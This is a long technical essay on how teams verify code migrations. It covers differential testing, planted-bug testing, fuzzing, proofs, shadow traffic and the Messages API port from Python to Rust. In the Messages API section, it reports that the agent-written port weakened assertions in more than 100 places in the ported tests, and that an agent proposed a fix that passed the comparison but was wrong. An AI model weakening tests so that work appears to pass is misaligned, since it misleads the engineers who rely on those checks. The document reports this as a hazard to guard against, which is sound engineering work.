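A benchmark comes with its tests, but a team migrating its own program usually has to build them. It needs an oracle, meaning a way to judge whether the program's behavior is correct, that works on both the old and new versions. It also needs evidence that the oracle detects mistakes.

### Building tests that both versions can run

A billing program might have two tests. One submits an order for three items and checks that the invoice comes to 30.00. The other calls a private function and checks that a price cache holds three entries. The first is a black-box test, so it also works on a port, while the second depends on the old program's internals.

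Anthropic recommends sorting existing tests into these two groups and rewriting the black-box ones so they can run against either program. Other agents then check the rewritten tests for weakened assertions. The internal tests are still worth reading, because each one records something a developer once worried about. If the cache test exists because prices used to change halfway through an order, a black-box test can check directly that prices stay the same throughout an order.

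A library has no command line to test, so Okhravi and colleagues compile the C and Rust versions into shared libraries with the same function names, which lets one test program load either version. The Rust version has to keep C's function signatures, which requires some unsafe code, but it can then replace the C library without changes to the programs that use it.

Tests that pass on the old program describe it correctly but may still miss errors. To see how well they detect errors, engineers plant bugs one at a time, for example by replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting an assignment, and count how many the tests catch. Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that translate C into Rust with language models and found that only *Heimdall*'s check had been tested on translations known to be wrong.

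This omission can let a broken check go unnoticed. One of VERT's checks was supposed to compare the C and Rust versions of a function in a final assertion, but the program didn't reach that assertion in any of the check's 90 recorded passes. A single deliberately wrong translation would have exposed the fault, because it would have passed too. In another system, SACTOR, a test printed that it had failed but ended with the exit code for success, and the check read only the exit code.

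Planted bugs that the tests miss also show where to add tests. When Hassnain planted bugs in four file utilities, the tests missed 935 that might have changed the programs' behaviour. Of these, 619 were in code that the test inputs never ran.

### Comparing the programs step by step

With differential testing, the team doesn't have to write down the expected outputs, because they come from running the old program. Suppose a billing program reads an order, adds the current time and a random reference number, and saves an invoice.

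The team first chooses which orders to test. Saved orders resemble real use, but the tests also need unusual inputs. Hassnain's scripts tested integer arguments with the largest and smallest values of their type and with numbers next to powers of two. They also gave programs empty, binary and very large files. One unusual input can reveal a difference that many ordinary ones miss. Syzygy's developers reported that their translation system's Rust port of Zopfli, a file compressor, passed a million random inputs of at least ten characters each. But when the input is empty, the port writes nothing, while the original C program still writes a final block.

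Both programs must start from the same state. The test restores the same database before each run and gives both programs a fixed clock. It is safer to record the random numbers the old program drew and supply them to the new one than to give both generators the same starting value, or seed, because different languages can turn one seed into different numbers. The team should also run the old program twice. If its two outputs differ, something that affects them is still uncontrolled.

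The comparison should cover everything on the team's list of observable behaviour. When RustMap checked its port of bzip2, another compressor, it repaired the port's output with a recovery tool before comparing it. The check passed on RustMap's test files, although the ordinary bzip2 program rejects every file the port writes. Some differences, such as the spacing of console messages, may be harmless, and a test can remove them by converting both outputs to a standard form before comparing them. But by Hyrum's law, somebody may depend on the spacing, so the team needs a reason for each difference it ignores.

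Floating-point numbers usually need a tolerance. With 64-bit values, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A port that adds numbers in a different order can therefore differ in the last digit without containing a mistake. For four of the systems, Hassnain accepted relative differences of up to one part in a million. That would be far too loose for the billing program, where money should match exactly, because a missing cent would pass on any invoice above 10,000. In a physical simulation, someone who understands the quantity should set its tolerance before seeing the results, or the team may widen it until the port passes.

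A plugin for Claude Code, described in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026), automates much of this procedure. It runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs within declared tolerances. It also generates unusual cases and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. It then gives a verdict of proven, partly proven or not proven, where "proven" means only that the tests passed. A check in which nothing ran counts as not proven, which should prevent empty passes like VERT's.

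### Two ports without a ready-made test suite

When Mike Krieger moved his internal tool from Python to TypeScript, he had no test suite like Bun's to reuse. Claude wrote a small script that ran seven real-world scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Krieger treated every change in behaviour as a bug. A separate repair agent worked on each failing scenario, and the process continued until all seven passed.

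Seven scenarios cover very little of a 165,000-line program, so Claude designed a larger end-to-end test suite. For four nights in a row, it ran the suite unsupervised, fixed what broke and ran it again. Anthropic reports that this caught small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have predicted, but doesn't say how many. A final check compared the output of every command with the Python original. This was probably enough testing for an internal tool whose users could report problems to its developers, but a bank would need more.

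Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes a harder case, a simulator of underground reservoirs for a European energy operator. Its 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 had no test suite, and the documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments. The team also wanted a new design in C++, so nobody could check the port line by line.

In one of Mistral's examples, a Fortran subroutine that calculates gas density takes no arguments and returns nothing. It reads pressures from memory shared by the whole program, loops over every cell of the simulated reservoir and writes the densities back to shared memory. The C++ version takes the gas properties and one pressure as arguments and returns one density, and the calling code now runs the loop. This makes the two hard to compare, because a test has to capture the shared memory that the Fortran code uses.

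Before the migration, Mistral added subroutines that save the Fortran program's state at chosen points, and a test framework that loads the saved state into C++. In one run, the Fortran code produced a gas density of 42.71834, which became the expected value for the C++ module. Saved states let engineers test a module before they have ported the modules that run before it. They also narrow the search for errors. If the densities match and the next saved value does not, the error is in the code that runs between those two points.

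Mistral defined agreement as numerical equality in the final results and at intermediate points that the client's reservoir engineers considered critical. The intermediate points matter because two errors can cancel out in a final total. A reference value written to seven digits, like the density above, implies a tolerance of roughly one part in ten million.

Numerical agreement does not measure code quality. In Mistral's first attempt, one agent translated each subroutine on its own over a week. The program worked, but it reproduced Fortran's shared memory and jumps in C++ syntax. A second attempt, with separate agents for planning, coding, testing and review, produced better code but stalled on difficult bugs. Mistral finally had a person run the coding, testing and review agents one module at a time.

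### The Locksmith Loop

Old business programs often lack both tests and usable test data. The Locksmith Loop, developed at American Express, generates test data while comparing a COBOL program with its Java port. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present it in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* as a way to find errors before integration testing.

A fixed translator first turns the COBOL into Java, with one Java method for each COBOL paragraph (a named block of code). Mocks, which stand in for databases, files and other programs, then let both versions run on ordinary computers instead of a mainframe. Each test case specifies the starting values of the program's variables and the mocks' replies.

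Next, six search algorithms look for test cases that reach new branches (new outcomes of a decision such as an `IF`). One tries every pair of values for two inputs, such as an account type and a status code. Another keeps choosing values that have reached new branches before. The search stops when two consecutive rounds reach no new branches. All six had totals within two or three branches of each other, which suggests that the remaining branches could not be reached by changing the inputs available to them.

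At that point an AI agent proposes a change to the program. For example, a COBOL paragraph that reverses payments might run only after a database returns a rare status. The agent can let the test set that status directly or, failing that, insert a call to the paragraph at another point. The system makes the same change in the COBOL and the Java, and keeps the change only if it lets the tests reach new branches and the two versions still agree. The search then resumes from the newly reached code.

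To agree, the two versions must enter the same paragraphs, perform the same outside operations in the same order and finish with the same variable values. When they differ, the agent proposes a change to the translator, so the correction applies wherever the same pattern occurs.

| Program | Lines of COBOL | Branches reached | Paragraphs reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C (open source) | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) | 16 of 16 |
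| CBSTM03A (open source) | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) | 24 of 25 |
| Internal program resembling production code | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) | 135 of 142 |

Of the paragraphs reached, eight in CBSTM03A and 25 in the internal program became reachable through the changes to the code. The Java matched the COBOL in all 166 test cases for the internal program. This result does not measure how well the translator worked at first, because the loop repairs the translator whenever the two versions disagree.

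Forcing a path to run also weakens the evidence. If the Java version had the wrong condition for reversing a payment, a test that skips the condition would still pass. The inserted call might also run the paragraph with values that never occur together in real use. And because the comparison tracks paragraphs, the method requires a port that keeps the old structure, so it would not have worked for Mistral's redesign.

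### What branch coverage does not establish

A test can reach a branch without using a value that would reveal an error in it. For example, a COBOL program that divides 10.00 by 4 and stores the result to two decimal places gets 2.50, and so does a port that uses floating-point arithmetic. Dividing 10.00 by 3 runs the same lines, but the COBOL program stores 3.33 while the port keeps 3.3333 and further digits.

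A later American Express study, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), measured how much this matters on a COBOL program of 33,429 lines. Its search found values that triggered a branch when a paragraph ran alone, then worked backwards, paragraph by paragraph, to starting values that would produce them. Unlike the earlier search, it did not force paths open. The study counted a branch only if a complete run of the COBOL program reached it.

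The resulting 849 test cases reached 78.1% of the branches and 95.7% of the paragraphs. They exposed 61 defects in the Java and eight in the mocks and other test equipment. Once both versions agreed on every case, the researchers planted 450 bugs in the Java, and the tests caught 214 of them (47.6%). The table covers the 379 planted bugs in code that the tests reached.

| Planted bug | Reached | Caught |
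|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
| Changed comparison operator | 43 | 22 |
| Shifted field in an overlapping record layout | 19 | 6 |
| Array position off by one | 37 | 11 |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 |
| Wrong sign in a packed decimal, a COBOL number format | 37 | 6 |
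| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The tests were very good at detecting missing steps but poor at detecting slightly wrong ones. They missed every rounding error, which is worrying in a program for a payments company. Of the 32 surviving bugs the researchers examined, six did not change the program's behaviour, and the other 26 needed values that no test reaching that code had used. Covering more branches would not necessarily catch these 26. The tests need amounts that don't divide evenly and values just above and below each limit.

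The tests also did not fully check calls to databases and other programs. Each test case included recorded replies to these calls, about 244 in a typical case, and both versions received them in order. The comparison checked which calls the Java made and in what order, but for 44,993 calls across the test cases it did not check the data the Java sent. A port could therefore look up the wrong customer and still receive the recorded reply for the right one. The study also excluded runs that ended in an error, and it ran the COBOL with GnuCOBOL, an open-source compiler that may not behave exactly like the mainframe's.

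### A port that passed 2,621 tests and failed every task

In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) ported OpenAI's Codex agent from about 648,000 lines of Rust to fewer than 53,000 lines of Python and tested the port with real services instead of mocks. They compared two ways of finding errors, unit tests and running both versions on the same real tasks.

The Python port passed 2,621 unit tests but then scored 0% on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 tasks such as compiling an operating-system kernel. The Rust version solved 47.5%. The port scored zero because the script connecting it to the benchmark bypassed most of its code, not because the translation was faulty.

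The Python port requested a type of tool that OpenAI's service rejected, so every request fell back to an older interface. No unit test caught this. Installing the port also disturbed Python packages that some tasks needed, a problem the Rust version never had. As Wang and Sengupta corrected these faults, the score rose from 31.3% to 45.0%, and a complete rerun after the last fix gave 42.5%. On a second benchmark, built from real bug reports, the Python version solved 59 of 80 tasks and the Rust version solved 56.

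Two versions of a program can score similarly and still behave differently. On Terminal-Bench, the Python and Rust versions solved 25 of the same tasks, Rust alone solved another 13, and Python alone solved another nine. Some of this difference is chance, because the language model that both versions call gives varying answers. Running the Rust version several times would show how much. With 80 tasks, the results are consistent with anything from a six-point lead for Python to a 16-point lead for Rust. The benchmark was useful for finding bugs, but it is an imprecise measure of whether any remain.

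It also exposed a bug that the two versions shared. When the account's quota ran out, the service could return an empty reply, which both versions treated as a finished task. Comparing the old and new versions would never find such a bug, because both handle the empty reply the same way.

### C to Rust under TRACTOR

DARPA is paying for much of the current work on checking ports from C to Rust. Its TRACTOR programme aims to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports a $5 million award to one team from four universities. Another team is building a two-part system, which Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* presents as a way to address both the unsafe code C2Rust produces and the unpredictable errors language models make.

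MIT Lincoln Laboratory judges the results with tests, some of them hidden from the teams. The first public set contains 150 C programs. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that the published results combine all the teams, so outsiders can't tell which tool failed on which program.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes IDEAS, an Intel tool that tests a port from C to Rust before it is finished. The tool translates one function, data structure or global variable at a time, and a wrapper makes each new piece of Rust look like the C it replaces. It then runs the tests on the mixture of C and Rust, and translates the piece again if they fail. Because the neighbouring components are the real C code instead of mocks, the tests can detect some broken contracts at the boundary as soon as they appear.

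Intel tried the tool on TRACTOR's second set, 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. With GPT-5.4, 63 projects passed all their tests when the tool had no test results to use, and 70 passed when it did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number rose from 73 to 75. The scores come from the same tests that guided the repairs, so the improvement may be smaller on other inputs.

Intel also translated a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories, without running any tests along the way. About 112,000 lines of C became 116,000 lines of safe Rust that compiled. The `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. The tool had also left several file operations as stubs.

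Repairing this took eight hours of a person's time and about $6.50 in model usage. Afterwards, a benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. These two checks cover only a small part of what the 112,000 lines of code can do.

Tests are becoming cheaper to write. Claude Mythos Preview wrote equivalence tests for 68 C libraries from the second set. The tests called only the libraries' public functions, covered 88% of branches on average, and cost about $13 per library. When Intel used them to guide translation, the results were as good as with tests written by experts. The libraries had at most 3,500 lines each, and Arvinte and Cornelius expect that translating larger programs will require a reliable way to divide them up.

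### Fuzzing, bounded checks and proof

Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches code earlier inputs hadn't, then alter it slightly to try to reach more. They can still miss rare conditions. If a function misbehaves only when a 32-bit argument equals 123,456,789, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding it.

Fuzzers also raise false alarms. When Hassnain fuzzed 36 defective functions from VERT for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported failures for 24, but only six of those reports were genuine. For the other 18, it had not found an input on which the C code's behavior was well defined and the two versions disagreed.

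Symbolic execution replaces the concrete argument with an unknown x. At the test for 123,456,789, it follows both outcomes and solves for a value of x that leads to each. The number of paths can double at every decision, so large programs become unmanageable. Bounded model checking limits this growth by covering all inputs and executions only up to fixed bounds, such as a maximum number of loop repetitions.

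A proof can remove those limits. Kim and colleagues use translation validation, which checks each translation separately instead of proving that the translator is always right. They compile the C and Rust programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both can produce. One AI agent matches the two programs' arguments, for instance a C pointer and length with a single Rust slice. A second agent writes a proof that the Rust program refines the C program. The proof assistant Rocq checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.

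One example program copies a list, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The proof starts with the same list in the old and new programs. Both copy the list and sort the copy, so their sorted lists match. At the start of each turn of the loop, both are about to compare the same two neighbours, so either both stop with the same answer or both move on to the next pair. This argument works for a list of any length that the program can accept, while a check limited to 14 turns can miss an error on the fifteenth.

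The methods differ in what a pass establishes, how large a program they have handled and what they do about code outside the part being checked:

| Method | What a pass establishes | Programs reached | Calls to outside components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | No difference on the inputs generated | Single functions and small programs, up to a file compressor | Runs the real component or a mock |
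| Bounded model checking (VERT) | No difference within the limits | Short C programs, 13 lines on average | Needs the component's code or a model of it |
| Symbolic execution (RustAssure) | No difference on the paths explored | Mostly single functions | Replaces some calls with stubs |
| Symbolic equivalence (*Heimdall*) | Equivalence where all calls to kernel helpers succeed | Small programs inside the Linux kernel | Assumes that they succeed |
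| Refinement proof (Kim and colleagues) | Correct on every allowed input, if the compilers and library models are right | Up to 154 lines, plus a case study of a small image library | Uses written descriptions of library functions |

Proof is affordable for small functions. A validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. People still had to decide which inputs to allow for each program and review the counterexamples. Of the 26 counterexamples the system found, 23 were false alarms, because the C source had undefined behaviour and the compiler had chosen one specific behaviour for it.

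The older tools did worse on the same 519 translations. VERT reported false counterexamples for 120 translations that Kim and colleagues proved correct. In 65 of these, it had supplied impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. RustAssure produced no result for 298 translations.

Calls to outside software are a bigger obstacle than cost to proving a whole system correct. Kim and colleagues described the behaviour of 25 C library functions and 49 Rust ones. They proved that the C descriptions match the models they had built of those functions, but the Rust descriptions have to be assumed correct. Someone could write a similar description of a database or a payment service, but the proof would then depend on that description being right, and perhaps nobody knows exactly how the service behaves.

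## Comparing old and new on live traffic

Users of a running service send it combinations of settings and data that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains why this is a problem for agents. Agents do well at the many tasks that, like a Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. With a live system, checking can be harder than solving, because users rely on quirks outside the test suite, as Hyrum's law predicts, and it is hard to define "correct" in a way that covers them all.

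Testing every combination of features is rarely practical. A service with 20 features that can each be on or off has 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one second each, testing them all would take 12 days, according to *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 news report on Anthropic's migration. A team can instead use real requests as its tests and the old system's responses as the expected results.

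### Shadow traffic step by step

Shadow traffic consists of real requests copied to the new system while users still receive only the old system's answers. GitHub helped popularise the method in 2016 with Scientist, a Ruby library. A programmer marks a piece of old code and its replacement, and Scientist runs both, returns the old result and records whether the new one matched. It also records any errors the new code raises, without users noticing them.

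The same method works for a whole service. Suppose a shop is porting its order service, and a customer orders three mugs:

1. The old service handles the order and replies to the customer.
2. A copy of the order goes to the new service in the background, so a slow or broken port can't delay the reply.
3. The new service works out its own answer without changing anything outside the test.
4. A program compares the two answers, along with the data each service tried to store and send, and logs any differences.
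5. Engineers fix the new service and check that the differences stop appearing.

Step 3 needs the most care. If both services acted on the order, the customer would pay twice and the stock would fall by six mugs. A team can begin with requests that only read data, since repeating them is usually harmless. For other requests, the new service can write to a separate copy of the database, while a stand-in answers its calls to other services. When the new service tries to charge the card, the stand-in returns the reply that the old service received. The stand-in should also check that both services tried to charge the same card the same amount.

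Both services also need to read the same data. If someone else buys the last mug after the old service checks the stock but before the new one does, the services will return different answers even though both are correct. To prevent this, the team can record the values the old service reads and give them to the new one.

Copying every request can nearly double the computing work, so teams may start with a sample. However, rare faults take longer to show up in a small sample. If a service gets a million requests a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, a 1% sample will contain about one affected request a day, while the full traffic will contain about 100.

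The rule of three applies to a random sample of live requests only if the sample covers the right period. For example, a week of mid-month shadow traffic contains no month-end billing.

### Gradual release and rollback

The team can't use shadow traffic to test whether the new service can charge a card, because they have blocked the service from doing so. The next step is a gradual release, in which the new service handles real requests for a small share of users. The team might start with 1% and move to 10%, 50% and 100% as long as errors, response times and complaints stay normal. It is usually better to switch all of a customer's requests at once, since a customer whose requests alternate between versions could see inconsistent behaviour.

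If something goes wrong, the team rolls back by sending traffic to the old service again. This is quick if the old service is still running and a single setting controls where requests go. But rolling back doesn't reverse payments the new service has already processed or recall emails it has already sent.

Stored data can also make a rollback unsafe. Suppose the new service issues customer IDs too large for the old one to read. Once the first large ID is in the database, the old service can no longer handle every customer. The team should wait to issue large IDs until it no longer expects to roll back.

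### Anthropic's first attempt

Anthropic's Messages API is the interface through which customers' software and the company's own apps, such as Claude Code, use Claude. Anthropic wrote it in Python in 2023, when it did little more than forward requests to the model.

By late 2025 the API had much more to do. It checked each request, converted it into a form the model could read, split it into tokens and ran safety classifiers on it. It also separated the model's replies into text, reasoning and tool calls. Traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, so inefficient code became expensive.

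In 2024, an engineer had suggested moving to Go or Rust, but a colleague dismissed the idea. Anthropic first rewrote only the code that interprets the model's output. The Python program called the new Rust code, crossing between the languages three times per token. The change reduced the API's processor use by only about 8–10%, which Anthropic decided was not worth the extra complexity.

A full port avoids these crossings but requires far more code. Writing that code took much less work by 2026, and in May of that year Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Claude produced a first version of the API's core request path, the code that handles a request from start to finish, in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that checking it and preparing it for release took months.

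### Why 98% and a quarter can both be true

Anthropic had about 700 integration tests, which check how parts of the API work together. Unlike Bun's tests, they were tied to the old implementation, so they had to change along with the code. An inspection of the ported tests found more than 100 places where the port had weakened an assertion. A weakened assertion might check only that a reply exists, when the original checked its contents.

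In April 2026 the Rust version passed about 98% of the tests, but on production traffic only about a quarter of its inputs matched the Python version's. These inputs are the text that the API prepares for the model, which includes more than the customer's message.

The two rates have different denominators. The 98% pass rate counts each of roughly 700 tests once, so about 14 failed. The quarter is a share of compared production requests, so a common type of request counts many times. One mistake in a popular feature might make only one test fail, or none, and still cause a mismatch in most requests.

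A production match is also harder than passing a test, because a test checks only what its author chose to check, while the production comparison requires the whole text to be the same. If a request depended on 69 details, and the port had an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, the whole request would match only about a quarter of the time. Most of the actual mismatches probably came from a smaller number of mistakes in common features.

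Claude may respond in the same way to slightly different text, so three quarters of customers would not necessarily have received worse answers. The figure also doesn't mean that three quarters of the Rust code was faulty.

One mismatch involved emoji. The Python version replaced certain characters with codes, while the Rust version wrote the characters themselves. Python's standard library for JSON, a common data format, replaces them by default. It writes 👍 as `\ud83d\udc4d`, which takes 12 bytes instead of four. A test that decodes both outputs before comparing them will find the same emoji and pass.

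But the model receives the text without that decoding step. Claude accepts almost any text, so the difference causes no error, but it could change the answer. Programs that use the Messages API normally resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so one emoji near the start could cause a mismatch in every later request.

### Running the model once

A simple shadow test would have sent every copied request to Claude again. This would have used more computing power and could have counted the request twice towards the customer's bill and usage limits. It would also have made the results hard to interpret, because Claude can answer the same request differently each time.

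Anthropic therefore ran the model only once per request and compared the code on either side of it:

1. The Python and Rust versions each prepare an input for the model, and a program compares the two.
2. The model runs once, as part of the normal Python service.
3. Both versions process the same model output, but the customer receives only the Python version's reply.
4. A program compares the processed replies.

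A replay of this kind has to preserve how the model's output ended as well as what it contained. Foma (2026), in *Same reply, different turn*, tested this by removing the final marker from a made-up reply that called for a weather lookup, then sending the shortened version to a program twice. The program treated the reply as complete and ran the lookup when the stated length matched the shortened version. When the stated length was that of the full reply, it reported an error and never ran the lookup. A replay that recalculates the length from its recording would therefore hide the interruption.

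Anthropic also had to find the causes of mismatches without reading customers' requests or Claude's replies. For each mismatch, it recorded the processing stage, where in the text the difference began and how long it was. The same mistake tends to produce the same pattern, so engineers could treat thousands of mismatches as one problem. For example, if the Rust version omitted a 400-character tool description, many requests that used the tool would show a 400-character gap at the same stage.

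### How agents fixed the differences

A program grouped the mismatches every 10 to 30 minutes. When it found a new group, it alerted a Claude agent that coordinated the work. The coordinator assigned another agent to the problem and opened a Slack thread so engineers could follow along.

The assigned agent worked in an isolated environment, where it guessed at the cause and wrote its own request to reproduce the difference. It then changed the Rust code until both versions gave the same result. Comparing inputs took less than a second because it didn't involve running the model, so the agent could test many ideas quickly.

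An engineer then reviewed the change. If the engineer accepted it, the new code went back into the comparison on production traffic to check whether the pattern had disappeared. This second check was needed because the agent might have reproduced a similar difference with another cause.

In mid-May, one of the largest remaining mismatches involved web search. The Rust version had left the search tool's description out of the model's instructions. An agent proposed copying the description into a local file for the Rust code to read. The inputs then matched, but an engineer rejected the change.

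The description came from an internal service, which the Rust version would have to call before release, so somebody would have to replace the local copy. The copy would also have become outdated if the service's description changed. The comparison could not detect this problem because the copied text was correct at the time.

Anthropic recorded why engineers rejected such changes and what the right fix was, so later agents could use the information. In June, Claude turned about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited. One rule was to copy the Python version's behaviour exactly instead of guessing. Claude then searched the existing Rust code and found seven more places where it had guessed.

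The Python version also kept changing during the migration (Techkoll, *Anthropic flyttade Messages API till Rust och minskade CPU-användningen*, 2026). Anthropic added a check that required anyone changing the Python code to deal with the Rust version too. Without this check, new mismatches might have replaced the old ones.

### The September release

General customer traffic moved to the Rust version in September 2026. Anthropic reports that it did not have to take the service offline or pause work on new features. Processor use per request fell by about 70%. For requests from Claude Code customers, Anthropic measured a drop of about 20% in the median time before the first token of a reply arrived.

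The improvement in waiting time is probably smaller because customers also wait for the model, which the port did not make faster. A 70% reduction in processor use means the same processors can handle about 3.3 times as many requests. At its average growth rate since early 2024, traffic would use up the extra capacity in about five months.

These are Anthropic's own figures, but the account is useful evidence about checking a migration because it includes the low match rate in April and the fix that an engineer rejected. It does not give the cost of the months of work by engineers and agents, so readers can infer little about the whole project's cost from the week Claude spent on the first version.

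### LiteLLM's route-by-route approach

LiteLLM's gateway does a similar job to the Messages API, but it connects users to many companies' models. In June 2026, LiteLLM (2026) published a plan to move the gateway from Python to Rust one route at a time. Each route handles one kind of request.

LiteLLM's plan begins with the route for recognizing text in images, using a single provider, Mistral. This route has few settings and doesn't stream its replies. Once the Rust output matches the Python output byte for byte in production, LiteLLM extends the Rust version to other providers. It then repeats the process for the messages route, which adds streaming, and for chat completions, which has the most options.

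At first, the Rust code only converts data. Python still makes network calls, reads passwords and writes to the database. This makes comparison much easier, because running both converters on one request doesn't send or store anything twice.

The drawback is that data has to cross between Python and Rust while the migration is under way, including during streaming. Anthropic found that such crossings added too much overhead in its partial rewrite. LiteLLM plans to reduce them later by handling all the forwarding in one call to Rust, and then to replace the Python server. The plan mentions shadow traffic and a gradual increase in the share of requests sent to the new server only for that last step.

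LiteLLM set target dates of 15 August for text recognition, 1 September for the next two routes and 1 December for the full server. In August, agentgateway (2026), a competitor, found that the Rust mode did not yet support the OpenAI route used in its benchmark, though the mode did work with Anthropic's models.

In LiteLLM's own test, the Rust gateway handled 6,782 requests a second, compared with 453 for the Python version. In a separate test, it added about 0.05 milliseconds to each request instead of 7.5. Both tests measured only request forwarding, not a full production workload, so their results can't be compared with Anthropic's. A user waiting several seconds for a model's reply would hardly notice the 7.45 milliseconds saved.

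LiteLLM's approach also suits software that customers run on their own servers. Anthropic controls the Messages API and can copy requests as they arrive, but LiteLLM normally can't copy requests on a customer's servers. Instead, it can test each route and let customers decide when to enable that route. A mistake then affects fewer people, although LiteLLM may take longer to learn about it.

### Systems that cannot be compared this way

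Shadow traffic needs a steady supply of real requests, so it is little help with a program that runs once a year. Engineers can replay saved data from earlier years, but for a tax program, that data may not reflect this year's rules. Tests on live traffic also include few database failures or data centre power cuts.

Programs that run on users' own machines have to be compared differently. Kling compared Ladybird's old and new code by running both while he browsed the web. Collecting the same evidence from other users would require their permission and slow their browsers.

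The method is also less suitable for systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. Suppose an old controller in a chemical plant opens a valve by 10%, while its port would have opened it by 12%. The next temperature reading reflects the 10% opening, so it doesn't show whether the port would have kept the plant stable. Engineers can compare individual decisions on live data, but they need a simulator or a carefully limited trial to compare the effects of those decisions over time.

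An online shop that recommends products has a milder version of this problem. Customers respond to the old system's recommendations, so their next clicks do not show how they would have responded to the new system's.

Some migrations change the output on purpose. If a new order service splits one invoice into two, a direct comparison will report a difference for every order. The team can add the two invoices together and compare the sum with the old invoice's total, but this won't show whether each item is on the right invoice. To check that, the team has to write down the rule for splitting items and test it separately.

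## Where people still have to take over

Even when agents write nearly all the code in a migration, people still have to make many decisions, such as how a new order service should split an invoice. The table lists the main industrial cases, the work that remained and the checks that exposed mistakes.

| Migration | Share automated | Work left to people | What exposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, IDs from 32 to 64 bits | Model drafted 74% of changes | Correcting drafts, review, staged release | Builds, tests, reviewers |
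| Google, JUnit 3 to 4 | 87% of generated code went in unchanged | Review, which set the weekly pace | Builds, tests, reviewers |
| Airbnb, interface tests | 97% of files | Adjusting prompts, finishing the last files | Running each new test |
| Google, TensorFlow to JAX | 62–89% of checklist items | Review and correction | Checklists, builds, engineers |
| Ladybird, C++ to Rust | No figure | Choosing order and style, hundreds of prompts | Byte-for-byte comparison |
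| Bun, Zig to Rust | Nearly all the code | Rules, supervision, later repairs | Compiler, tests, reviewing agents, users |
| Copilot runtime, TypeScript to Rust | Most of the code | Links to other languages, builds, review | End-to-end tests |
| Mistral's client, Fortran to C++ | No figure | Choosing what to compare, directing agents | Saved states from the old program |
| Messages API, Python to Rust | First version of the core path | Months of checking, rejecting bad fixes | Production traffic |

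These percentages count different things, so averaging or ranking them would be misleading. Google counted a change as the model's if the model wrote the first draft, even when a developer then altered it. Airbnb counted a file only after it had passed every check.

### The work agents left behind

A person has to choose what the new program must preserve. An agent can list what the old program does, but the list doesn't show which differences the program's owners would accept. Mistral needed its client's reservoir engineers to say which intermediate values were critical, because a programmer who had never worked on a reservoir could not have identified them from the Fortran code.

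People also write the rules for the translation. Sumner's rulebook for Bun ran to about 600 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, and parts of it require expert knowledge of both languages. For example, Rust's compiler rejects code that holds two ways of changing the same data at once, which Zig allows. The rulebook lets an agent reorganise such code by copying out the value it needs, such as a length, before using the data again. It forbids the easier solution, a raw pointer, because the code would compile but bring back the risk Sumner was trying to remove. The agent also has to leave a comment explaining the change to anyone comparing the two versions.

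Writing rules like these takes about the same effort for ten files as for a thousand, so agents save the most labour in large, repetitive migrations. Correcting the rules takes longer than writing them, as Sumner found during Bun's port.

Some fixes pass every check an agent can run and are still wrong. The engineer who rejected the copied web-search description in Anthropic's Messages API knew that the text came from another service and would change. Agents can do some of this review. A reviewing agent caught Bun's double free, and Anthropic turned engineers' objections into rules for later agents, though an engineer had to make each objection first.

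Code review can easily become the slowest step. Google limited its weekly JUnit changes to what reviewers could handle, and its ID migration needed approval from 149 teams. An agent can edit another team's code in minutes, but that team may have a release next week and no time to review the edit. If the change affects an interface, several teams have to agree on the order in which they update their code.

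The last job is approving the release. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has been replacing its basic commands with Rust versions from a project called uutils. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, kept the old `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its long-term release that spring and put off the switch until version 26.10. The Rust versions still had eight bugs that could let an attacker swap a file after a command checked it but before the command acted on it. A test could have shown that the bugs existed, but Canonical had to decide whether they were serious enough to keep the Rust versions out of a release that companies would run for years.

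Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that agents can finish such projects in months, but that change management, the process by which an organisation approves and schedules changes to its live systems, still determines the pace. The guide therefore tells teams to define the target and the rules for promoting code to production before they start. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in attributing the delay to customers, but Google's experience supports the claim.

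The time that faster coding can save is also limited. If writing code takes half of a migration's time, an agent that writes it instantly can only halve the total. To save more, a company has to speed up review, coordination and release, or do less of them.

### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

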